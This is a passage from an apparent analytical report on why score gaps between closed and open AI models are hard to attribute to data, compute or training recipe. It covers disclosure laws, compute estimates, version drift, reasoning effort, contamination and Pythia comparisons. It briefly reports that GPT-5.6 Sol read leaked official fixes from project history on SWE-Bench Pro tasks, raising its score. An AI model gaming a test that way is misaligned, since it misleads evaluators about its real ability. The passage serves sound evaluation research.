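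Other companies' summaries have similar gaps. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by early August 2026. Its review, *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), reports that no provider named the specific websites it had crawled. Yet developers must list the sites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained when the template came out. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not give the version, so nobody can look up which pages were in it. The lab also criticised Google for covering many models with one document, as its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) does for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab found significant differences in how Google trained the models that its family-wide documents group together.

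The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. It also includes 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one. Each evaluated summary is graded for transparency and usefulness. Under the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, transparency measures whether the information is clear, accurate and consistent, and usefulness measures whether people can understand the training process and act on what they learn. The summary for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+.

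Even a summary with a top grade would not be enough to attribute a performance gap, because the law has a different purpose. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summaries should help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A novelist wants to know whether her books are in the training data, while an evaluator needs to know how much of each kind of text there was, how the developer filtered it, and how the amounts and filtering compare with those for the open model. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, by the lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), describes the template as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail".

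California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has the same limits. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training datasets. They must state where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed it, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, when they collected it, how they cleaned it and whether they used synthetic data. They must also give the number of data points, but a general range is enough. The law does not require them to disclose the proportions of the data mix, parameter counts or compute.

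Both laws can help an evaluator a little. For instance, if a developer reports using no synthetic data, distillation becomes a less likely explanation for its model's score. But even a complete description of both collections of text would not replace the missing training run.

### Gaps on the open side

Many open developers also withhold their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The definition requires a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, though not the data itself. None of the sixteen releases included such a description, which is close to what an evaluator would need to rerun the training with one factor changed.

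Some open-weight developers now disclose less about training than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship open-weight model at the time. Google published token counts for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, including 13 trillion for the 27-billion-parameter version. According to Kili Technology, Google published no token counts for any of the five sizes of Gemma 4, but credited the composition of the data for one of the results in its technical report. Kili sells data services and has an interest in drawing attention to this, but if its account is right, outsiders can download the model but can't examine the data that Google credits.

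The Dublin grades suggest that downloadable weights are a poor guide to how much a developer publishes about its data. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4 has a D+ on both measures, slightly below GPT-6 Astra on transparency, and Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 has a D and an F. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are among those listed with no summary. The high grades go mainly to fully open models, such as Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, which has an A and an A+. Outsiders can study the training of such a model in detail, but headline comparisons usually use one of the stronger open-weight releases, so the evaluator lacks a full account of the data for either model.

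### Estimating training compute

Outsiders have had more success with compute than with data, because they can sometimes work it out from other facts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its researchers fill in the figures in its database. If a developer reports its training compute, they use that number. Otherwise they prefer to count operations, which for a language model means using 6 × N × D. If they lack the numbers for that, they can start from the hardware:

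C = chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, an early model that generated images, took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at 30% utilisation the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

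Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2 70B to estimate its training compute by both methods, and the results nearly agree. In the notes to its benchmark data, Epoch AI multiplies 1.72 million chip-hours by the chip's speed and an assumed 40% utilisation, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 8.4 × 10²³ from counting operations. Meta also published the parameter count, token count and chip-hours for Llama 3 70B, but the chip-hours method gives 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 50% more than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ from counting operations. Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the two.

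With closed models, at least one number in the formula is usually a guess. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 chips (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Suppose it used exactly 100,000 chips, each as fast as Nvidia's H100, which peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A run of 30 days at 30% utilisation would take 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while 120 days at 50% would take 5.1 × 10²⁶, almost seven times as much. Faster chips would raise both figures.

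Epoch AI has made some estimates from even less information. Its estimate for Mistral Large, a closed model, starts from a report that the company spent under €20 million on training. At the listed price of €1.90 per chip-hour, €20 million buys about 10.5 million hours on H100s, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation. This treats the €20 million ceiling as the actual cost and assumes that Mistral paid the listed price. For the closed version of GLM-4, the developer mentioned "ten trillions of tokens" but did not give the model's size, so Epoch AI's researcher used an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters from elsewhere and arrived at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

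People also try to infer a closed model's size from its price, its speed or patterns in its output. Larger models generally cost more to run and take longer to produce each token, but prices also reflect profit margins and discounts, and speed depends on the hardware and on how many users share it. Even a good estimate of size would not reveal the number of training tokens, so the training compute would also remain unknown.

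### Compute inferred from scores

When there is too little information for any of these methods, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark results. Its researchers collect scores for many models whose compute is known and fit an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, in which the score rises with compute. If a model with unknown compute scores 80%, its estimated compute is the amount at which the curve reaches 80%. The researchers check the method by leaving out some results and seeing whether the estimates remain reasonable, and they combine the result with whatever else they know about the developer's hardware.

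This is a sensible way to guess how much compute a company used, but it is circular as evidence about why the company's model scored well. Suppose the closed model that scores 80% used three times as much compute as the open one that scores 65%, and had better data that was worth another factor of 3.1 in compute. An analyst who knows only the open model's compute finds the point on the curve that corresponds to 80% and concludes that the closed model used 9.4 times as much. A second analyst who takes that figure from a database will then wrongly conclude that compute explains the whole gap and data explains none of it.

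The second analyst would have got the same answer if the true compute ratio had been 1 or 30, because the estimate came from the gap itself. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate less noisy, but a developer with better data would probably score above the curve on most of them, and the method would count that advantage as compute each time. Epoch AI sometimes restricts the comparison group to models with similar algorithmic efficiency. For leading models from 2024, that meant models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This improves the estimate if the closed developer's methods were about as efficient as the group's, but part of explaining the gap is establishing whether they were better.

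Epoch AI tells users to exclude compute estimates based on benchmark scores when they analyze how scores depend on compute. Its database records the estimation method so that users can filter these estimates out. Scores can also influence an estimate less formally. In its note on GPT-4o's compute, for example, Epoch AI gives no number but observes that the model is more capable than GPT-4.

### How uncertain the estimates are

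Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to its estimates, each with a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means the true value probably lies within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. To see what these factors mean for test scores, take the logarithm of each and multiply by the same slope of 0.79. For the speculative band,

0.79 × log₁₀(31) = 0.79 × 1.49 ≈ 1.2 logits.

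Suppose a model's estimated compute predicts a score of 50%. If the true compute were at the low or high end of the band, the prediction would be as follows.

| Label | 90% band for compute | Effect in logits | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× | ±0.38 | 41% to 59% |
| Likely | ±10× | ±0.79 | 31% to 69% |
| Speculative | ±31× | ±1.18 | 24% to 76% |

Predictions based on a speculative estimate can therefore differ by more than 50 percentage points, while the gaps that researchers try to explain with it are often 10 or 20 points. Even predictions based on a confident estimate can differ by up to 18 points.

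The labels are only approximate. Each covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size together and reflects whichever recorded value is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests. In its documentation, Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the calculation relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, but in its index table it labels GPT-4 "likely". Its notes give a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP around an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is narrower than the "confident" band.

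### Grok 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2

Three models in the table behind Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison show how these uncertainties affect explanations of performance gaps. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 are closed, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is open-weight.

| Model | Released | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Label | Index score (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 (144 to 154) |
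| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 (146 to 158) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146 (143 to 152) |

If the estimates are right, xAI used almost eight times as much compute as OpenAI for a slightly lower score, and about 120 times as much as DeepSeek for a score one point higher. On a benchmark where the 0.79 slope held, 120 times the compute would raise a score from 50% to 84%. Something else must then have made up for DeepSeek's smaller scale, as with DeepSeek-R1 and o1. Timing may have helped, because DeepSeek released its model five months after xAI did and could use methods developers had found in the meantime.

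The compute comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 is much less certain than the point estimates suggest, because both estimates are speculative and their errors combine. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the 90% band for the ratio between the two models extends a factor of about 130 in either direction from the point estimate, and there is about a one in four chance that GPT-5 used more compute than Grok 4. The pair therefore can't prove that OpenAI had better methods than xAI, since it is uncertain which model used more compute.

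GPT-5, a closed model, leads the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 by about four points, and this gap is just as hard to explain. OpenAI used an estimated 16 times as much compute as DeepSeek, but on the same assumptions the 90% band runs from about a quarter as much to nearly a thousand times as much. At the low end, OpenAI used less compute, so its lead must come from something else. At the high end, it used so much more that DeepSeek's data or recipe was probably far better. An evaluator therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's data and methods were better or worse than DeepSeek's.

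The comparison between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 is more reliable. The uncertainty range for the ratio of Grok 4's compute to DeepSeek-V3.2's runs from about 2 to about 7,400, so xAI very probably used more. That is enough to reject the claim that compute alone determines scores, but it doesn't show how large DeepSeek's compensating advantage was or where it came from.

Many of the closed models that evaluators most want to explain have no compute figure. In the same table, the compute entries are blank for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which score between 156 and 158, and for the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Some recent open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, also have no figure, although anyone can count their parameters. An analyst who studies how compute relates to scores has to drop all these models or guess their compute. Dropping them removes the leading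 closed models of early 2026 from the analysis, and guessing their compute from their scores brings back the circularity.

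## Differences that come from the test or the product

A score also depends on things that happen after training, such as which questions and settings the evaluator chooses and what search, filters or other software the company may add to its model. Two models with identical training would get different scores on an arithmetic test if only one could use a calculator. Part of a gap between a closed and an open model may therefore have nothing to do with scale, data or training recipe.

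Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems with drawing conclusions from tests of closed models. Companies change their models, sometimes without announcing it, so two tests under the same model name may have used different models. Outsiders cannot separate the language model from the product it is part of. The product also returns only text, but many tests need the probability the model gave each possible answer.

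### Changing versions and the ChatGPT dispute

OpenAI has released three dated versions of GPT-4o, and a request for plain "GPT-4o" may reach a different one after each release. Companies also retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat tests run on them. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that lets users choose an exact version and promises to keep it available and unchanged. An evaluator can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by keeping a copy, though hardware, software and numerical precision can still affect its answers.

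Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The June version of GPT-4 did far worse than the March version at judging whether 500 numbers were prime, and many readers misread this as a loss of ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero, even if neither could test whether a number is prime. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They thought all four versions were equally bad at the task and only their usual guess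 had changed.

They distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour. A model acquires capabilities in its main training run, which is too expensive to repeat often. Later fine-tuning is much cheaper and affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. The study's code test had a similar weakness, because it did not check whether the code itself was correct. The June version of GPT-4 added ordinary text around its programs, so its output no longer ran without editing.

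Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite and correctly identified only 2% of the primes. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its lead came from writing out the steps.

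The two teams' results are compatible because the teams used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen's team drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Checking only those three factors and otherwise answering "prime" would score about 91% on the revised test. The March version's 84% is therefore good evidence that it looked for easy factors, but not that it could test whether a number is prime.

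An evaluator who compared GPT-4 with an unchanged open model on the revised test would have found that GPT-4 had lost 33 points relative to the open model in three months. The most likely cause was a change in post-training that made GPT-4 answer immediately, and a different prompt might have recovered some of the loss. A smaller model or worse pre-training data would not have been a sensible explanation.

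### The model and the product

Michaelov and colleagues use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of telling how much of a product's performance comes from the language model and how much from the software around it. Even if an evaluator could test the model alone, the results would not show how much of its advantage came from data, scale or training recipe.

Most chat products add a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that comes before the user's question. Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers considerably, and Anthropic is one of the few companies that publish any part of theirs. Products may also give the model tools such as web search or a calculator, which let it answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. Filters can lower a model's score by withholding a correct answer, which the evaluator then marks as a failure.

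Results also depend on the decoding strategy, the rule that picks each token from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. The rule may always take the most likely one or draw at random in some way. Closed products seldom disclose it. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on data-analysis tasks, each at its default sampling settings. This is a reasonable way to compare products as customers receive them, but the defaults may differ between models.

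Some products also have fallbacks, such as a second model that answers when the first one declines. Mozilla notes that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol "are scored as deployed systems with fallbacks" on the Artificial Analysis index. Mozilla puts an open model only two points behind Fable 5, a gap small enough that a fallback could matter. Because Fable 5's score comes from more than one set of weights, the model's parameter count and training data would not fully describe the system that was scored, even if Anthropic published them.

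A customer choosing between two products has no reason to remove these parts, since they come with the purchase. The parts become a problem when someone uses the comparison to explain how the models were trained. An evaluator can run an open-weight model alone, then add a tool to see how much it helps. Closed products may let users switch some features off, but outsiders cannot check what is still running.

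### Reasoning effort

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often choose how much effort a model spends on this. The weights are the same at every effort level, so differences in score between levels do not come from further training. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models, each run at several levels. One test was AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, which each model attempted ten times per level. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Terra scored 7.3% with reasoning switched off, 89.7% at low effort and 97.0% at the highest level tested.

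The choice of level also changes the gap between models. The table compares the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol with the open-weight Kimi K3 on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Model | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| AIME 2026 | Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.0% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
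| GPQA Diamond | Kimi K3 | 84.2% | 91.5% | 94.3% |

On AIME, Sol leads by 31 points at low effort and by 9 at the highest level. Measured in logits, the gap grows from 2.7 to 3.4, but Sol got only one of 300 attempts wrong at the highest level, and two more mistakes would have reduced the gap to 2.3. On GPQA, Sol is 7 points ahead at low effort and 1 point behind at the highest level, which is well within the margin of error.

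Setting both models to "high" reasoning effort does not make the comparison equal, because each company defines its levels differently. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3 stops reasoning when it reaches a token budget, and Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 in training for using too many tokens. Sun's team also used different levels, running Kimi K3 at "max" but the closed models one level lower because "max" would have cost too much.

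The effect of effort varies with the model and the task. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Between the lowest and highest effort levels, GPT-5.5 rose only from 95.0% to 95.6%, while GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3%, so the gap between these two closed models shrank from 18 points to 11. The paper reports each model at its best effort level and warns that the resulting gaps "can conflate capability with effort".

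More effort can also lower a score. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, raised the effort level for Sol and a Gemini model on the same 200 questions. Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0%, but the Gemini model fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, so the gap widened from 44 points to 66. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the highest setting gives every model its best score.

The benefit of higher reasoning effort depends partly on training, since developers train models to use extra reasoning. A model that gains a lot from it may have a better recipe. But one score at one effort level is not enough to tell how much of a gap comes from that recipe and how much from the evaluator's choice of level.

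Agent tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, also require a choice of harness, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 and Sol at 88.8. It says that vendors ran most of the tests behind its listed results. Sun and colleagues ran both models in the same harness, Terminus-2. Kimi K3 scored 80.9% and Sol 85.4% at high effort, and 73.0% and 82.0% respectively at the highest levels tested. Sol's lead was therefore 0.5, 4.5 or 9 points, depending on who ran the test and how. Sun's team ran each task only once per effort level, so chance may account for some of the difference.

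### Tests that need probabilities

Some of the most informative tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to different texts instead of asking it for an answer. To test whether a model has learned a grammar rule, researchers can change a correct sentence slightly so that it breaks the rule, then check which version the model assigns a higher probability. Another test gives the model a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the situation should assign a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", even if it would have generated neither word.

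Evaluators can look up the probability of any word they choose in an open-weight model. According to Michaelov and colleagues, no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, is known to allow this. With other closed models, evaluators have to show the model two sentences and ask which is grammatical. This is a different task, because the model must also understand the question and reason about language. Earlier research suggests that the task favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Closed models are often both, so the task may exaggerate their lead.

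Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. An evaluator can list four options and ask for a letter, or use the cloze method, which presents only the question and checks which of the four answers has the highest probability as a continuation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried both methods on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They compared open-weight models from before and after November 2023, adjusting for training compute. The newer models led by about 7 points when they had to choose a letter and by less than 1 point under the cloze method. The questions were the same, so most of the lead reflected skill at multiple choice rather than greater knowledge. Nobody outside the company can run this check on a closed model that returns only text, not probabilities.

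### Contamination and training on the test task

A model can get better at a type of question through practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test when training a model. Unlike contamination, this need not involve the test's own questions or answers. For example, a developer who trains a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions from other exams has trained on the task without contaminating the test. The researchers consider contamination a violation, but task training acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

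A contaminated score may be a poor guide to how a model would do on new questions. Task training, by contrast, should help with new questions of the same kind, but it can make a model look better than its rivals at mathematics or general knowledge when it has only practised the format more.

Developers train on test tasks in several ways. The makers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instructions and answers in pre-training, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by their benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains on the closest. Even the top documents were only moderately similar to any question, so the method did not depend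 on finding copies of the test. Related text can still help a lot. When researchers continued training GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller model, text from the same domain as the test often helped as much as the test data.

To measure the effect of task training, Dominguez-Olmedo's team tested 56 open-weight models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have not been through a separate stage of post-training, and all had published token counts, so the team could calculate their training compute. It fitted the equation

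accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r,

where C is training compute, c is the level below which models only guess, α is the gain from further compute, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute. The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

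The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

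Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the team gave the practice material to one copy of each older model and not to another. The practised copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 higher on GSM8K, close to the newer models' lead. In the second, the team turned ARC Challenge and HellaSwag into multiple-choice tests. Newer models had almost no lead on these tests under the cloze method, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points in the multiple-choice versions. If the newer models had memorised the test questions, they should have done better under the cloze method as well.

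The practice removed one difference between the models, but their scores still varied with training compute. Compute explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores after the practice, up from 94% before.

The same procedure changed a comparison between developers. Before the practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 models, while the Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, scores in all three families rose with compute along nearly the same curve. On MMLU, the difference was made up by an extra 30 million tokens, read three times, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the text on which Meta trained Llama 2. An evaluator who had credited Alibaba with better training data would have been right only in the narrow sense that Qwen 1.5's data included instruction examples.

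Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later extended the method to 61 open-weight models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the method, average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, the average share of pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from differences in preparation. The largest models had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models at the top of current rankings.

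Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a method that needs no practice set, because accuracy can depend heavily on which set is used. On one mathematics test, it varied by more than 16 points. The model first learns the format from a single solved example by reinforcement learning. It then answers the test questions many times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, so it never sees the correct answers. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning led the original model by 27 points on average. After the original and the fine-tuned versions had all gone through the procedure, that lead almost disappeared.

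Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. However, their method is a form of reinforcement learning, so the original model may have quickly learned what the others had learned earlier. In that case the gains were real but reproducible with little training. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage, which suggests that distillation gave them something that practice alone did not.

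All of these methods change the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply them in the same way to closed models. Outsiders can show that unequal practice explains a gap between two open-weight models, but they cannot run the same check on GPT-5's lead over one of them. Developers also have good reason to give their models practice. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. If the organisers tuned every model before the test, under mild conditions there would be exactly one equilibrium, and it would rank models by their underlying quality.

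Answers can also leak during a test. SWE-Bench Pro asks models to repair real software, and the original test files include each project's history, where an agent can find the official repair. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the official repair on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest effort level tested. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at that highest level fell from 77% to 59%. The other seven models also did worse at their highest levels, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash's lead over the closed Claude Sonnet 5 grew from 5 points to 23. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 44 tasks.

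### Private benchmarks

Keeping the questions secret makes contamination much less likely. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public ones. The lag on public tests is close to Epoch AI's average of four months. On both kinds of test the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since.

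The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open model passed each one. The time between the two dates was one measurement of the lag. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so each threshold that these were the first closed and first open models to pass gave a lag of 4.3 months. The analysts collected about 110 measurements from eight private and nine public benchmarks.

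The analysts suspect that developers of open models leave more test material in their training data, or train more closely on the kinds of task in public benchmarks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that leading American companies pay very large sums for new reinforcement-learning environments, and that the developers that follow them, often Chinese, buy these later at a steep discount. He expects the Chinese developers to keep up on a popular benchmark if someone can build an environment that resembles it. He presumes that they concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than the leading closed developers do, but he calls it naive to attribute their success to that alone.

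The private and public benchmarks also differ in what they test. All three benchmarks in the analysts' "reasoning" category, where the lag was longest, were private. Open models might be further behind on those tests because the questions are secret or because the models are weaker at that kind of reasoning. Secrecy and subject are confounded here, as data and scale are in comparisons between developers.

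Some of the extra lag may come from how evaluators run the models. To keep private questions from reaching a developer, they often use open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the questions. These companies sometimes run a model slightly worse than its developer would, which can be hard to detect. Closed models may also have had an advantage on some of the private tests, which would have lengthened the measured lag. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and the ARC-AGI questions have passed through closed companies' APIs.

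Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck. Many benchmarks also left out important models, and the analysts relied largely on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether a missing model would probably have passed a threshold first. Some of the older scores came from the models' developers.

A better test of the contamination explanation would use public and private versions of the same benchmark. Tomitsuka and colleagues built something close to this with Argo-Bench, which uses records from a simulated food delivery company. They published one simulated world and kept a second, with different customers, couriers and answers, for official scoring. If an open model did much better on the public world than on the private one and a closed model did not, memorisation would be a good explanation. Similar results on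 both worlds would make memorisation unlikely, but they would not rule out practice, because both worlds pose the same kinds of task.

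## What comparisons within a model family isolate

Developers often release a model in several sizes under one name. Comparing the sizes avoids much of the confounding between companies, because one developer chose the data and the recipe for all of them. If a small and a large model have the same data, d, and the same recipe, r, then

effect of size = Y(large, d, r) − Y(small, d, r).

If two models in a family share training data and a recipe but differ in size, an evaluator can look up both scores and see how much the increase in size changed performance. The result holds only for that data and recipe. A developer with different text or a different post-training method might gain more or less from the same increase in size.

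### Pythia

EleutherAI designed the Pythia family for comparisons of this kind. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each one on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order. It published the data, the code and 154 checkpoints of every model.

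Small inconsistencies are easy to introduce. In the first version of the family, three of the models processed twice as much text between updates as the others, and the two largest followed a slightly different schedule. The team did not expect these differences to matter much, but it retrained the whole family to remove them, and its findings held up.

The recipe still varies with size in its learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The rate falls from 10 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest. A single rate would have suited some sizes and handicapped others, so "the same recipe" has to mean the same way of choosing the settings. Biderman and colleagues valued consistency above high scores, so they kept design choices that researchers expected to hurt small models. Pythia models still performed about as well as models of the same size from OPT,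 an earlier Meta family.

The table gives scores for five of the model sizes. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. In the two ARC tests, it answers school science questions, and in WSC, it identifies what a pronoun refers to.

| Parameters | LAMBADA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 18.5% | 37.4% | 18.1% | 36.5% |
| 410 million | 51.6% | 52.1% | 21.3% | 56.7% |
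| 1.4 billion | 61.6% | 60.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 6.9 billion | 67.3% | 67.3% | 31.3% | 36.5% |
| 12 billion | 70.5% | 70.2% | 31.8% | 54.8% |

Scores on the first three tests rise with size, and since the data and recipe are fixed, size is the cause. WSC scores do not rise with size. Five of the eight models score 36.5%, probably because each of those models gave the same answer to nearly every question. We can learn little about the effect of size from a test that is too hard for the whole family, even when the data and recipe are fixed.

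EleutherAI also trained a second set of eight models on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, so comparing the two sets at one size isolates a change in data. At 12 billion parameters, the model trained on the original text scored 70.5% on LAMBADA, and the one trained on the deduplicated text scored 71.0%. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication overall.

### Variation between training runs

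A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and, usually, the random order of its training text. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different scores, so a score difference between two model sizes is evidence about the effect of size only if it is larger than the differences that seeds produce.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each on the same 210 billion tokens, changing only the random starting weights. They then measured the standard deviation of the scores, s. If the scores are roughly normal, two such runs will differ by less than

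1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8 × s

in 95% of cases. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, s was 0.21 points, so a difference of more than 0.6 points would be unusual. On ARC-Challenge the same threshold is 2.2 points, on the programming test HumanEval it is 3.1, and on COPA, which has only 100 questions, it is 6.0. The half-point between the two largest Pythia models on ARC-Challenge could easily be chance, while the 52-point rise on LAMBADA across the family could not.

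*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar check on Pythia's smaller models. It repeated the training with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. Larger models consistently did better, except on tests where models of every size scored near chance.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, and in both the training error had jumped partway through. Most families have only one run per size. If that run is bad, an evaluator will see a dip in the curve and may mistake it for an effect of model size.

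Models with similar scores can also give different answers. van der Wal and colleagues compared models of the same size question by question, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, κ was only about 0.5. A benchmark average is therefore a steadier basis for comparing model sizes than any single question or small group of questions.

### Parameters and tokens

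Every Pythia model was trained on the same number of tokens, so training compute rises in proportion to parameters. The family's scores therefore show the effect of adding parameters at a fixed number of tokens, but not the effect of increasing both together.

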